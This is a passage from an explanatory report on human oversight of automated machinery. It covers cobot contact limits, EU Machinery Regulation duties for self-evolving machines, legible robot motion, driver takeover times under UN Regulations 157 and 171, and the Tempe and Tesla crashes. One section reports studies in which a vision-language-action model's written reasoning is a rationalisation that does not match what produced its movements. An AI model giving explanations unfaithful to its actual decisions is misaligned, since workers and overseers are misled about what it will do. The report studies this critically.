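The remaining method, power and force limiting, allows some contact between the robot and people but keeps it below the standard's limits for force and pressure. IBF Solutions reports that this method has become much more important in recent years because it usually works without a fence. The force limit matters most when a broad surface, such as the padded side of the arm, hits somebody, while the pressure limit matters most at edges and points, where a modest force acts on a small area of skin. The gripper and the part it holds can therefore exceed the pressure limit even if the arm is well within the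 force limit.

The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In a transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that can move aside, such as an upper arm. In a quasi-static contact, it clamps a body part in place, such as a hand against a bench. The limits are generally higher for transient contact because the load lasts only a moment.

Designers have to treat free impacts and clamping separately because the force in clamping depends on more factors. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force of a free impact is about v√(km), where v is the speed and m combines the moving mass of the arm with the mass of the body part. Halving the speed therefore halves the force. Halving the arm's moving mass reduces it by less, particularly when the arm hits something as light as a hand. In clamping, the motors can keep pushing after the impact, so the force also depends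 on how strong they are and how quickly the controller detects the resistance and stops the arm.

Clamping deserves the greater attention because just over half of the Korean accidents involved someone being caught or crushed. The cheapest remedy is often to rearrange the equipment around the robot. If the gripper always stays at least a hand's thickness from the bench, or passes only over open space, most of the clamping points disappear without any new software. In the 1984 case, the safety bar was a hazard because it stood too close to the back of the robot.

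### What the Machinery Regulation adds in 2027

The European Union has new requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times so that they remain safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The arm at the bench might learn a smoother path to the tray, but it must not learn to exceed its speed limit. The European Union also requires such machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators.

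New record-keeping rules require every machine's control system to be able to log new versions of its safety software, and data on interventions, for five years after each upload. If software in a self-evolving machine performs a safety function, the rules also require the machine to record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for one year.

These records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those of the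 AI Act. This argument is strong on the quality of training data but weaker on records, because the decision log might capture such a failure, though only an authority could demand it. A manufacturer could also argue that a model which stops learning before sale is not self-evolving and therefore needs no decision log.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, until the Commission adds the AI Act's requirements to the Regulation, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Social Europe objects that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not yet guarantee. Machines that manufacturers lawfully place on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale under the old rules.

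An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless cart that carries parts between benches, has a human supervisor who watches it from a distance, though not continuously. The machine must report its operation and position and raise an alert when it needs help. The supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not run.

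This form of remote intervention is deliberately limited. The cart's own control system must perform the safety functions even while it obeys a remote command, so a supervisor cannot order the cart to drive into a person it has detected. The cart also needs an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Under another clause of the Regulation, designers must avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, so the supervisor has to rely mainly on alerts. Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alerts fail remains unanswered.

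### Learned controllers and humanoids

This scheme depends on someone being able to predict what the robot will do. A risk assessment under ISO 10218 covers a particular tool, workpiece, task program and intended use. A controller that has learned from examples may choose a new movement each time it sees a new arrangement of parts, so an engineer has no fixed program to check.

Engineers can contain much of this problem by separating the learned software from the safety functions. The learned controller proposes a movement, while a simpler safety controller enforces limits on speed, force and position and stops the arm if it crosses one. This suits the requirement to stay within a defined movement space, because a designer can express that space as coordinates. A "defined task" is harder to enforce, because a robot whose task is to hand over parts could present a screwdriver point first without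 leaving its space or exceeding its speed limit.

Learned software that performs a safety function itself, such as a camera system that detects people, is a harder case. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess self-evolving safety systems based on machine learning. To show by testing alone that such a detector reaches performance level d, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would give 95% confidence that the detector fails dangerously less than once per million hours. Fifty robots running day and night would take almost seven years to complete the test, and retraining the model might invalidate the result. Using a conventional scanner alongside the camera avoids most of that work. Processing time also affects how far the robot must stay from people. In the separation example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time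 adds 26 centimetres to the minimum distance.

Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because many of them stay upright only while their motors are working. A category 0 stop cuts the power, so the robot may fall on the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop is better if the robot can first sit or kneel, but this takes time and depends on the controller that may have caused the emergency. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing but is not allowed as an emergency stop. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and these two requirements conflict for a two-legged robot.

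Existing standards only partly cover humanoid robots. Part 1 of ISO 10218 can apply to arms on a moving base in a factory, but ISO excludes the hazards of the base's movement and any use where the public has access. ISO has a separate project, 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Such work can take years. The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The Machinery Regulation will apply to factory humanoids from January 2027 whether or not a suitable standard exists. A humanoid that works autonomously in a warehouse would probably count as autonomous mobile machinery and need a supervisor. The supervisor could tell it to stop, but stopping safely would depend on the robot's legs.

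## Does it help workers when a robot shows or explains what it will do?

Annex III, point 1.1.6, of the EU Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine to communicate to operators its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way they can understand.

Point 1.1.6 is about ergonomics and aims to minimise operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It does not mention collisions, so a manufacturer might be tempted to use a display that calms people without helping them predict the arm's next movement. A manufacturer could also argue that the words "such as" make "what" and "why" only examples, and show just the next movement. An authority could reply that the phrase joins the two with "and".

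The clause covers operators but not other people nearby. *Designing Intent* (2025), a design framework for industrial robots, recommends different signals for bystanders, collaborators and people who share control of the robot. For example, a colleague walking past the bench needs to know where the arm will swing, but not which part it will fetch.

For the arm at the bench, a light on the tray it will reach into next would be a reasonable solution. A screen could add a reason when the arm departs from its usual order, such as "brackets first, because the screw tray is empty". The manufacturer could test whether workers understand the signals by pausing the arm just after each one and asking them where it will go. The Regulation sets no pass mark for such a test. It does require that information not overload the operator, which counts against announcing every movement aloud.

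### Movement that reveals the goal

The arm's movement can itself serve as a signal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. These properties can conflict, because the most efficient path to one object often starts much like the path to its neighbour.

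Suppose the brackets and screws both lie 60 centimetres ahead of the gripper, the brackets 10 centimetres left of centre and the screws 10 centimetres right. The arm is going for the screws. A worker who expects efficient movement will judge each object by how cheaply the gripper could still reach it. If both objects seemed equally likely at the start, the researchers' model reduces to this:

P(screws) = e^(−V_s) / (e^(−V_s) + e^(−V_b))

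V_s and V_b are the lowest costs of continuing from the gripper's present position to the screws and to the brackets, respectively. The table uses an illustrative cost of 0.5 per centimetre of path and shows the probability after the gripper has moved 20 centimetres forward.

| Path to the screws | Sideways position at that point | P(screws) | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (predictable) | 3.3 cm to the right | 69% | 60.8 cm |
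| Wide (legible) | 10 cm to the right | 91% | 62.4 cm |
| Very wide | 30 cm to the right | 99.7% | 80.8 cm |

The wide path is less than two centimetres longer than the straight one and makes the goal much clearer. To find such paths, a legible planner maximises this probability over the whole movement, with extra weight on the beginning. It also needs a limit on exaggeration, because the very wide path scores highest and a worker might well take it for a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration helped novice users only up to a point. Beyond that point, the movement confused them and they became less confident that they knew the goal.

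Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared three kinds of movement using a real two-armed robot and 18 people from the local community, five of whom had a technical background. The robot fetched coloured cups for tea orders, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and gather the matching ingredients. Every participant worked with legible movement, predictable movement and "functional" movement, which avoids collisions but may twist and take an indirect path.

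When the cups stood close together, legible movement cut the time people needed to identify the right one by 33% compared with predictable movement. When the cups were far apart, the two kinds of movement did not differ. Functional movement was much worse than either, but the researchers deliberately tested the least legible of several functional paths, so this result is close to a worst case.

The total time for an order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable movement. Some participants identified the cup early but looked back at the robot to check, so they lost part of the time they had gained. Participants also felt equally safe with both kinds of movement. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible movement improved perceived safety, comfort and trust.

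The benefit may be smaller in a factory. A worker soon learns the path of an arm that repeats the same sequence every 40 seconds. Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional movement might be enough for repetitive tasks that need no coordination. Legible movement should help most when the arm's next move varies.

### Lights, projections and headsets

Lights are a simpler signal. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a robot with lights that are green in normal operation, yellow when a hand enters an outer zone and red when the hand comes closer. Lights suit a noisy plant where the worker is busy with another task and has to notice when the robot needs help. However, they show only the robot's current state, not where the blade will go next. A projector can draw the planned path on the work surface, or the boundary at which the robot will stop.

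Displays that show what a robot intends to do may save time. According to *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Hietanen and colleagues tested projectors and headsets that showed safety zones and the robot's intentions during diesel engine assembly in 2020. Robot idle time was more than 50% lower, and total working time 20–24% lower, than at a workstation where the person and the robot did not collaborate. Some of the saving may therefore come from sharing the space rather than from the displays. A shared workstation without a display would have been a better comparison.

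*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays that gave the same information. Thirty people, with an average age of about 26, walked between tables in a cluttered room while a robot dog scouted ahead, to simulate a search of a collapsed building. Half wore an augmented-reality headset that drew the robot's position and planned path over the real scene. The others saw both on a phone map. The researchers froze the task three times, blanked the view and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next.

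The headset helped people locate the robot but not predict its movements. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of 15 phone users. The groups did not differ significantly on the equivalent questions at the other two pauses. Headset users were not significantly better at judging whether the robot could hit them or where it would go next, even though red arrows on the floor marked its path 4.5 metres ahead. They were also no better at noticing a remote-controlled car, an overhead obstacle or a passer-by.

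Eye-tracking data may explain this result. Headset users spent less time looking at the map, but they spent the time saved looking at the virtual graphics rather than the room. Their workload and walking time did not differ significantly from those of the phone users. Both groups could see the planned path, so the experiment can't show how much either display helps compared with no display.

Other studies examine whether people understand the signal. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) reports that people interpreted a robot's visual cues accurately when they handed it an object. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people ten short videos each and asked them to predict a robot's next action from its movement, lights, text or sound. The signals conflicted in some videos. Online videos let researchers compare many signals, but the viewers are not doing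 a task or within the robot's reach.

The tea, headset and video experiments support the claim that a good signal can help people locate a robot or infer its goal sooner. None of them involved factory workers at their own machines or measured collisions or near misses, so it is still unknown whether such signals prevent injuries.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also rely too much on a robot's signals. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, first showed each participant how a guide robot behaved in a calm situation. They then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

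The researchers then tried other kinds of failure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that only errors during the emergency persuaded people not to follow the robot. Even then, some went the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This result should not be applied too directly to factories. Only 13 people had seen the robot fail beforehand. All 13 followed it, but with so few people, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as one in five (at 95% confidence). The participants, who included university students, may have guessed there was no fire, followed out of politeness, or assumed the experiment required it. A worker who has spent months beside the same robot arm also has far more experience to help them judge its signals.

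An error in the moment changed people's behaviour while an earlier one did not, which seems relevant to factories. If workers respond similarly, telling them in training that the projected path is sometimes wrong may have little effect once they are busy. It would probably be safer for the projection to disappear as soon as the controller cancels the planned path. Participants in the tea experiment who looked back at the robot lost a little time, but designers should be reluctant to train workers out of that habit.

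### What a worker can use during a movement, and afterwards

A spoken reason takes too long to be useful while a robot's arm is moving. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "brackets first, because the screw tray is empty" takes about three seconds, and an arm moving at one metre per second would finish most reaches before the sentence ended. A worker with a hand in the way needs to know where the arm is going, preferably before it starts, and the reason for the movement doesn't change what they should do. If a light comes on one second before the arm moves, a worker with a typical reaction time has about half a second left to move away. Separation monitoring is still necessary because a worker who is looking elsewhere can miss the light.

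Once the arm has stopped, the worker has more time but needs to find out why it stopped. A red light shows that something is wrong, but not whether the gripper has lost air pressure, a part has jammed or the scanner has detected a worker's sleeve. If the screen shows that the air supply is the cause, a technician can check the valve from outside the fence instead of reaching into the gripper. This could matter a good deal, because many of the Korean accidents happened during maintenance and other abnormal jobs. The Machinery Regulation requires automated machinery to have a connection for diagnostic equipment, but an operator without that equipment still needs a readable message.

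Knowing a robot's reasons also helps technicians program it. A technician who sees the arm take a long route may assume the planner made a mistake. If the screen shows that the direct path would cross a zone with a lower speed limit, the technician can move the tray rather than remove the limit.

If a worker slows a robot arm after finding a loose bracket, the worker on the next shift needs to know why, or they may turn the speed back up. Bainbridge described process operators who came in early to pick up this kind of knowledge. The factory has to keep its own notes on the reasons for such changes, since the logs that the Machinery Regulation requires are only for the authorities.

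These advantages follow from the nature of the work, but controlled experiments have tested them much less than they have tested signals. A good experiment would measure whether an explanation leads to a better decision. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) shows why trust alone is a poor measure. In its experiment, participants either let a robot deliver medicines by itself or steered it remotely. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers had set its chance of success at 75%, so a message that restored trust did not make the next delivery more likely to succeed. An explanation such as "I cannot open heavy doors" would be more useful if it were true, because people could then steer the robot on routes with heavy doors.

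### Do written reasons match the movement?

Some newer robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. Some of these models write out a chain of reasoning first. A manufacturer could show that text on a screen and claim to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement to explain why the robot acts. But the text would mislead workers if it did not reflect what produced the movement.

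In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after a round of training that rewarded accurate paths. After training, the model often chose a better path even where its written reasoning had not changed or had become worse. They also point out that reasoning can fit both the scene and the manoeuvre and still be a rationalisation, because the model may compute its path without using the text.

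The best way to check an explanation is to change the cause it gives. If the model writes that it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, it should drive straight on when researchers edit the tree out of the image. At the bench, an engineer could refill the screw tray and see whether the arm still fetches the brackets first. Foutter and colleagues also trained a model to write reasoning more consistent with the scene and with its own steps. It responded to rare altered scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model, so training can at least partly improve the link between text and movement.

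In another model, the written reasoning clearly did affect the movement. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the model a corrupted instruction in simulated robot tasks, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. A person could therefore correct such a robot by editing its reasoning, but errors in the text would also cause errors in the movement. Corrupted reasoning did the most damage in tasks where only the language specified the goal. The written reasoning may have less influence when the scene makes the goal obvious.

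Even if the text does guide the movement, the arm may fail to carry out the plan. For example, the plan might be to place a bracket in the worker's left hand, but the arm releases it too early. *Do What You Say* (2025) focuses on this kind of failure and proposes checking the written plan against the physical result while the robot is running.

A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by using separate sources to show what the robot will do and to explain why. Models of this kind commonly output a short series of planned positions, which a projector can display directly. Regardless of the written reasoning, the projection then shows the path the arm will follow unless the controller changes its plan. The warning can be no longer than the plan, so a controller that plans one second ahead gives the worker at most one second of warning.

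## Can a driver take back control in time?

A driver supervising a level 2 car may have only a second or two to correct a mistake, often without warning, but should already know what is happening on the road. A fallback user called back to drive a level 3 car gets more time, but may have been watching a film and have almost no idea of the traffic around the car.

### What a level 3 car must do before it hands over

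*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers level 3 systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads. Countries that apply it check each new type of car against it before approving the system. It took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself while it brings the car to a stop.

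Few drivers have used a level 3 system. Honda leased about 100 cars with one in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, which worked at up to 60 km/h at first and later at up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system that works at up to 60 km/h.

The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic stop. The table shows the sequence at 130 km/h for a driver who does nothing, assuming the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds.

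| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning, with a sound, a vibration or both, and switches off films and games on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more intense and adds something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
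| About 19 s | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for | 524 m |

The ten-second minimum applies to both planned and unplanned requests for the driver to take over, except after a severe failure, such as a loss of braking, when the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must also issue the request early enough to stop before the exit without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down sooner. For unexpected roadworks, heavy rain or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

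The car has to keep driving after it issues a takeover request. If there is a stationary lorry ahead, Regulation No. 157 requires the system itself to stop in time, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. It may delay handing over until the danger has passed. The driver's role is therefore to take over when the system cannot continue, rather than to brake in an emergency, but this only works if the system detects the lorry.

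A fallback user also has to stay available. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also keep detecting at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign might not get a warning for 30 seconds. The car can then wait another 15 seconds before issuing a takeover request, and must normally wait ten more before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled almost two kilometres by then. Such a delay would be alarming in a level 2 car, and is acceptable here only because the car is doing all the driving.

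### How long do people take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the most comprehensive figures, combining 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, which leaves more than seven of the ten seconds unused. A car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

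Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation depends on how urgent the situation was. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people tend to take longer when they have more time. Takeover time therefore measures how soon people choose to act as well as how soon they can. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the two in future research.

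Holding a phone or tablet had one of the largest effects on takeover time, adding 1.33 seconds on average, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. A visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. Regulation No. 157 leaves a gap here, because it requires the car to switch off films on its own screens when it needs the driver, but the car has no control over a phone in the driver's hand. The driver must put the phone down before taking the wheel, so a phone mount might save more time than a better warning sound.

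Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. In real traffic, a good level 3 system might issue few requests, so more of them would resemble the first. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. All this suggests that ordinary drivers may be slower than the average, though real danger could also make them faster.

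*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 real-world takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, which took about 1.1 seconds on average. This does not settle whether somebody watching a film could take back control in time, because the cars were in test programmes, where drivers are paid to watch the road and their job is closer to level 2 supervision.

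### Why the average is the wrong target

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how long drivers take to resume control when they are not under time pressure. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a secondary task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. With the secondary task, they were slower on average and their times varied more.

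A car following the sequence in Regulation No. 157 could have stopped about eight seconds before the slowest of these drivers took over. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody was in danger and the regulation's warnings escalate, but it still supports the advice in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) to design for the full range of takeover times instead of the average.

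The range of takeover times matters because some drivers take much longer than average. A mean of 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds is typical of the experiments. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for reaction times because it has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would take more than 6.6 seconds and one in 1,000 more than 9.2 seconds.

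Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover results improve as the time available rises above what the driver needs, but get worse again if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Recommendations from the experiments they list range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers had different goals. In one, ten seconds was acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

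Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long this driver will take in this situation and add a buffer. Across the experiments they compared, the recommended time averaged about 8.7 seconds, six seconds longer than the takeover time. This is close to the ten seconds in Regulation No. 157. Takeover time remains difficult to predict, though, because poor light or an obstructed view can impair the cameras that track where drivers look, and measures of mental state are even less reliable. The car must also detect the problem early enough. To give a driver 15 seconds at 130 km/h, it must do so from 542 metres away, which may be feasible for roadworks on a digital map but not for a mattress that has just fallen off a van.

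Researchers also disagree about some of the factors a car would need for such a prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic added about half a second to takeover time compared with an empty road, although few studies made this comparison. A later synthesis of 51 studies, *systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, associates more traffic with shorter times. Both findings could be right, since a busy road makes drivers hurry but also gives them more to look at.

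### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

A driver can take hold of the wheel before knowing how to respond. Liang and colleagues distinguish between getting into position to drive and consciously controlling the car. They cite studies in which the time people needed to get into position varied little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They count the takeover as complete only at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel.

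Even takeover time can mislead. A driver might look up from a film, see brake lights and immediately swerve left. The takeover might take an excellent 1.5 seconds, but there is a motorcycle in the left lane. Another driver takes four seconds, checks the mirror first and slows down behind the queue. The first driver did better by takeover time alone. To brake sensibly, a driver needs to know how far away the car in front is and how quickly the gap is closing. To change lanes, they also need to know what is beside and behind them, which they cannot learn from a single glance ahead.

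Regulation No. 157 deals with part of this problem. If a driver responds to a takeover request only by holding the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it hands over control. It can check that they are looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road ahead, or that their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. A driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attentiveness checks would catch someone who reaches for the wheel while still reading, but they cannot show whether the driver has noticed a particular hazard, such as a motorcycle.

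After the handover, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to a level 2 function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This makes drivers less likely to think the car is still steering when it isn't, but it also gives them the whole task at once. The car is allowed to reduce some corrective steering gradually to help them get used to the task.

To judge the quality of a takeover, some researchers record whether the driver crashed, how close the car came to a collision or how hard the driver braked. Others measure how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane, how much its speed changed or how unsteadily the driver steered. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality and no accepted standard. The choice of indicator can reverse a result, because a driver who brakes hard to avoid hitting a queue of traffic does badly on smoothness but well on collisions.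 It seems reasonable to start with collisions and near misses and to use smoothness only to compare drivers who avoided both. However, collisions are so rare that an experiment with 26 people may not contain any.

### Supervising a level 2 car

At level 2, there may be no request to take back control. If the car drifts towards a barrier because the lane markings are worn, for example, the driver has to notice. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets the rules for these systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car must check that the driver is still involved.

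Cars check whether a driver's hands are on the steering wheel in two main ways. The older method measures torque, the slight twist that a hand applies to the wheel. It needs little extra equipment because cars with power steering generally already have a torque sensor. But a driver who holds the wheel lightly may still get a warning, and a driver who is reading messages can avoid one by tugging the wheel every so often. Some people have hung weights on the wheel to simulate a hand. The other method uses touch sensors in the rim, which are better at detecting hands but don't detect where the driver is looking.

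The other method uses a camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, to follow the driver's eyes and head. It addresses the more important question for a supervisor, who needs to see a hazard before doing anything about it. Dark glasses and awkward lighting can interfere with it. Regulation No. 171 requires cars to monitor both hands and gaze, and in its original version sets these limits above 10 km/h:

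- If the driver's hands are off the wheel for more than five seconds, the car must display a request to put them back. It can wait up to five seconds longer if it confirms that the driver is looking at the road. It must add a sound or vibration within ten seconds of the first request.
- If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must issue a request to look back at the road. The dashboard does not count as the road. If the driver ignores the request, a stronger warning follows within three seconds, and within another five seconds an instruction to take control immediately.
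- If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to bring itself to a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first stronger warning.

A driver who looks away and never looks back could therefore travel for 18 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h the car covers 650 metres in that time, and it need not give any warning during the first 181. Manufacturers can set shorter limits. If the situation permits, a glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, so the regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. If the car begins a stop more than once because the driver does not respond, it must not let that driver switch the system on again during the same trip.

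The United Nations acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered. It also warns that as the assistance improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and supervise it less carefully.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a car under automated control. Uber was developing the system to drive without supervision, but an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene, so she had the same job as a level 2 driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and footage from an interior camera.

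| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg. The car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software classifies her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changes the classification, it discards the record of her earlier movement, so it does not predict that she will cross the car's path. |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but a built-in delay of one second stops it from braking. |
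| 0.2 s | The delay ends. The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the wheel. |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

Uber had added the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's own system was driving. The alert gave the operator a fifth of a second to react, much less than anyone needs, but she would not have needed it if her eyes had been on the road. The car was about 110 metres from Herzberg when the radar detected her. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would need about 81 metres to stop. A person may see less than a radar at night, but the safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

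The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up only about a second before the impact. The board found that she had been visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it seldom checked the camera recordings of its operators. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

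The limits in Regulation No. 171 would barely have helped with that last glance. They allow a system to wait five seconds before first asking the driver to look at the road, so the request could have come just as she was looking up. Monitoring earlier in the trip might have prevented the crash, because it would probably have detected her repeated glances at the phone, and Uber could then have stopped her from driving.

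### Tesla and the US safety regulator

Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, brought supervised steering to far more drivers. For years it relied mainly on steering torque to check that the driver was involved. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. A software update made the warnings more prominent and set stricter rules for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

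NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough information, an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for at least five seconds. That is about twice the average takeover time in the experiments, so most of these drivers would have had time to respond if they had been watching.

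At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had been in further crashes. Drivers also had to choose to activate part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable supervised system. The first, opened in October 2024, followed crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The second, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and follows reports of cars running red lights or moving into the wrong lane. Better monitoring would help with a driver who isn't looking, but even a careful driver may have very little time to intervene if the car suddenly pulls out at a red light.

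### Can monitoring keep a supervisor attentive?

On one reading, these crashes show that manufacturers let drivers stop paying attention and that better monitoring can solve much of the problem. The Tempe operator looked at a phone in front of a camera that nobody was using to warn her. Autopilot mainly checked for a hand on the wheel, which could not show whether the driver saw a parked fire engine. Camera monitoring with strict limits would have addressed both failures. Locking inattentive drivers out of the system for the rest of the trip would also give them a reason to change their habits.

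The other reading is that people cannot sustain prolonged supervision, however closely the car monitors them. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited support this. A driver on a three-hour motorway journey may keep looking ahead, pass every camera check and still react late because the car has correctly handled the last thousand vehicles. Improving the software makes this worse because the driver sees fewer reasons to stay alert. Monitoring also adds warnings, and drivers may learn to respond to those instead of to the road.

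The first reading better explains the Tempe crash and many of the Autopilot crashes, because the drivers had time to respond and their main failure was not looking. That is reason enough for cars to have effective gaze monitoring. The second explains why monitoring is unlikely to be enough on long, uneventful journeys, where a driver can look at the road without taking much in. A manufacturer that relies on the driver to catch a sudden fault within a second is repeating Uber's mistake, even if a camera shows that the driver's eyes are on the road. Automatic emergency braking should therefore remain active while the car steers itself, as Regulation No. 171 requires.

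## Who intervenes when nobody sits at the wheel?

A level 4 car can stop safely on its own, but a stopped car can block a junction, and some situations require knowledge that the software lacks. Companies that run driverless vehicles therefore employ people in distant offices, mostly to provide remote assistance. Tesla also permits remote driving in rare cases.

### How a car gets help

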